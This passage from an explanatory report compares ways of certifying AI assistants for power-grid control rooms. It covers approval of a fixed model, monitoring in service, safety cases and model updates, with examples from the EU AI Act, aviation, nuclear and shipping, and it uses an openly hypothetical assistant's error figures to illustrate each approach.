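A grid assistant would therefore normally get no outside certificate under the Act. Its developer would check compliance internally and sign a declaration. This is a weak basis for trust if the grid company has no other evidence, as the hospitals' experience with the first sepsis model suggests. The company can still demand independent tests in its purchase contract.

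Whether a grid assistant is a "safety component" is also debatable. A supplier could say that it isn't, because the operator makes every decision and the grid has separate protection equipment. But the assistant's purpose is to prevent overloads, and an operator who accepts bad advice could black out a city. The case for including an assistant is stronger when operators have no time to check its advice. A tool that only prepares background information for a later decision may be exempt.

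The start dates for the EU's high-risk AI duties changed in 2026. Under the old schedule, according to an earlier European Commission document, most of these duties would have started on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the changes final approval in June. Duties for systems on the list of high-risk uses, which is how power-grid systems are covered, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Other new rules, described in THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), apply from 2 December 2026.

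Railways and air traffic control have no equivalent single date. Under Articles 106 and 108, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries, so an assistant's developer has to wait for those rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 to 15.

### Watching the system in service

Every approach needs some monitoring after approval. EASA's proposal would have organisations define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The 2024 concept paper adds that recording should start automatically before or when the system begins to operate, and that investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs from the records. After an incident, they may also need to know what the user was doing, which could require voice recordings or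 images of the workstation.

Supporters of a monitoring approach want certification to rest more on such records, because they come from the real operation and don't depend on a list of test scenarios. Whether it can depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal a problem. Suppose the assistant's error rate in single-line outages rises from 6 to 16 percent, perhaps because new solar farms have changed the power flows. The company reviews these cases in batches of 100 and investigates any batch with 12 or more errors. The first full batch after the change would trigger an investigation about nine times in ten. If the error rate had stayed at 6 percent, only about one batch in 60 would trigger one.

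If the system makes ten recommendations a day, a quarter of them during single-line outages, a batch of 100 outage cases takes 40 days to fill. In that time, operators would receive about 16 wrong recommendations instead of six. A company could accept this if operators can usually correct the errors, but not if a single error could cause a blackout. At 100 storm cases a year, a storm batch would take a year to fill.

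The calculation also assumes that somebody finds out which recommendations were wrong, which is often impossible when the operator rejected the advice. Monitoring in service is therefore a poor substitute for testing before deployment when failures are rare or severe, though it can reveal that the tests missed something.

Ship certification is a useful compromise between a single approval and constant review. Classification societies, which inspect ships against technical rules, normally survey a ship every year and renew its certificate every five years. A grid assistant's approval could likewise expire unless the company showed, say every year, that the assistant's results still matched the tests.

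### Arguing for the operator and assistant together

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole operation. For a grid company, the claim might be that blackouts are no more likely with the assistant than without it. The argument divides this into smaller claims, for example that the advice is accurate enough within the approved range, that operators receive a warning when conditions fall outside that range, and that they can run the grid if the assistant fails. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results, alarm records or exercises with operators.

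Britain's standard nuclear site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to derive the limits and conditions of safe operation from that case. Under the same rule, if the safety case for a grid assistant relied on operators checking its advice by hand, the time they need for the check would become an operating limit, and the assistant could not be used for decisions that must be made sooner than that.

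In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States consider both the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy when assessing how significant an AI system is. A safety case can also rely on conventional protection around the AI, so that the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong. Power grids have only partial protection of this kind, because disconnecting an overloaded line protects the equipment but can help a blackout spread.

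In shipping, the classification society DNV uses claims, arguments and evidence in its recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). The practice covers the whole system that contains the AI, and the evidence must be updated as that system changes. It is voluntary guidance, so following it does not by itself show that a ship meets a legal requirement. Railways have long used safety cases for signalling equipment, so the format should be familiar to the people who would review a dispatching assistant.

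A safety case is prone to bias because its authors usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel meeting a hot pipe. The people who prepared and reviewed the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A grid company could make the same mistake by citing three years of calm weather as evidence that its system can handle storms.

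Persuasive writing has less influence on a fixed-model approval than on a safety case because the developer has to reach specified figures on set tests. But those tests can miss what a safety case is meant to examine, such as whether anyone can respond to a warning at three in the morning. A reviewer could reduce that influence on a safety case by requiring it to name the result that would refute each claim. The claim that operators will notice bad advice is hard to disprove, but a company can test whether they reject at least half of the wrong recommendations in simulated storms, and may find that they don't.

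### What a certificate tells an operator today

Suppose the regulator approves the hypothetical assistant for days with at most one line out and no missing measurements. Then, with one line already out, a second trips during an afternoon storm. The certificate is still valid, but it doesn't cover two lines out, so it no longer supports the assistant's next recommendation.

Certification can mislead unless people also learn its limits. EASA says assurance processes may influence a user's trust. It also warns that as AI systems become more reliable, people will rely on them without fully understanding their limitations, which makes errors more likely when a system fails. A certificate is the same in every situation, so it can't help an operator trust the assistant more on calm days than in storms.

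The approval can still help during the storm if it covers the runtime monitor. The operator would then know that someone had tested whether the monitor detects a second outage, how quickly it responds and how often it is wrong. That is a stronger reason to heed the monitor's warning about present conditions than general confidence in the regulator.

The control room also needs a short version of the approval. It could list the assistant's accuracy as 98 percent in normal cases and 94 percent in single-line outages, and note that nobody has approved it for storms or missing measurements. It should identify who did the tests, because a developer's own declaration under the AI Act is different evidence from an outside assessment.

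### After a model update

An approval for one version says little about the next. The earlier update raised the invented assistant's score from 923 to 940 out of 1,000 while introducing 40 new errors. The breakdown by scenario might look like this:

| Scenario | Cases | Old version right | New version right | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 600 | 588 | 597 | 11 | 2 |
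| One line out of service | 250 | 235 | 243 | 12 | 4 |
| Storm, two lines out | 100 | 70 | 62 | 18 | 26 |
| Missing measurements | 50 | 30 | 38 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 923 | 940 | 57 | 40 |

The new version is better overall but seems worse in storms. A regulator that looked only at the average would approve it everywhere the old version had been allowed. But the storm result isn't conclusive, because if the two versions were equally good in storms, a difference of eight or more in either direction would arise by chance nearly three times in ten.

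The decision then depends largely on who has to prove what. If the regulator has to show that the update is worse, the update goes ahead, but if the developer has to show that it is no more than five percentage points worse, the developer needs more storm cases. Even if the two versions performed equally well, the developer would need about 500 cases, or five years' worth at 100 storm cases a year, to have an even chance of meeting that standard with 95 percent confidence.

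A developer who releases an update every month gets only about eight fresh storm cases per version. Reusing old cases helps, but after several rounds the developer may end up selecting whichever version happens to do well on those cases. An independent tester could keep some storms secret and report only pass or fail, though repeated results would still gradually reveal something about them.

The company could also keep the old version for storms and use the new one for everything else. On this test, the combination gets 948 cases right, eight more than the new version alone. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the company chose the combination after seeing the results. The company would also have to maintain two models and tell operators which one was in use.

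Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the developer defined it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. For example, a developer might specify that monthly retraining may adjust the model to new demand data, as long as no scenario's success rate falls below a set minimum. This would work well for the 600 normal cases but badly for storms, where the minimum is hard to verify.

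The Act can also discourage updates. An assistant already in use when the high-risk duties begin is generally covered only after a significant change to its design, so a company may be tempted to keep an old model unchanged. If the assistant is built on a supplier's general language model, though, the company may not be able to do so, because the supplier could change the model after the assistant is approved. The company would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires enough notice before the supplier withdraws it.

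### Evidence that would favour each basis

Certification should rest mostly on proof for a fixed model if assistants approved this way failed about as often within their declared range as their tests predicted. A long silent trial, like the one for testing lists of scenarios, would also show whether they do.

Monitoring should count for more if it reliably detects a decline before much harm is done. A company could test this by giving line limits that are 5 percent too high to a copy of the assistant that no operator sees. The test should measure how many dangerous recommendations the copy makes before the monitoring team notices. The team shouldn't know when the fault starts, or they will look harder than usual.

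To test how well reviewers check safety cases, researchers could plant errors in the documents and count how many the reviewers find. One such error would be citing a simulator as independent evidence when it uses the same line limits as the assistant. Researchers could also compare the documents' claims about operators with what operators do in simulated storms. In the same trial, they could tell half of the operators only that the assistant is certified and give the other half the approved range with its success rates. If the first group accepted more wrong advice in storms, telling operators only about the certification would be harmful.

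The most direct comparison would be a forecasting contest. Before an assistant enters service, separate teams would predict how often it will fail in each scenario, one using the fixed-model tests, another the records from a silent trial and a third the safety case. An independent body would seal the predictions and compare them with the results two years later. Several companies would have to take part, because a team could do well by luck on a single assistant. The body would have to score storms separately, since a team could predict the annual total well from calm days alone.
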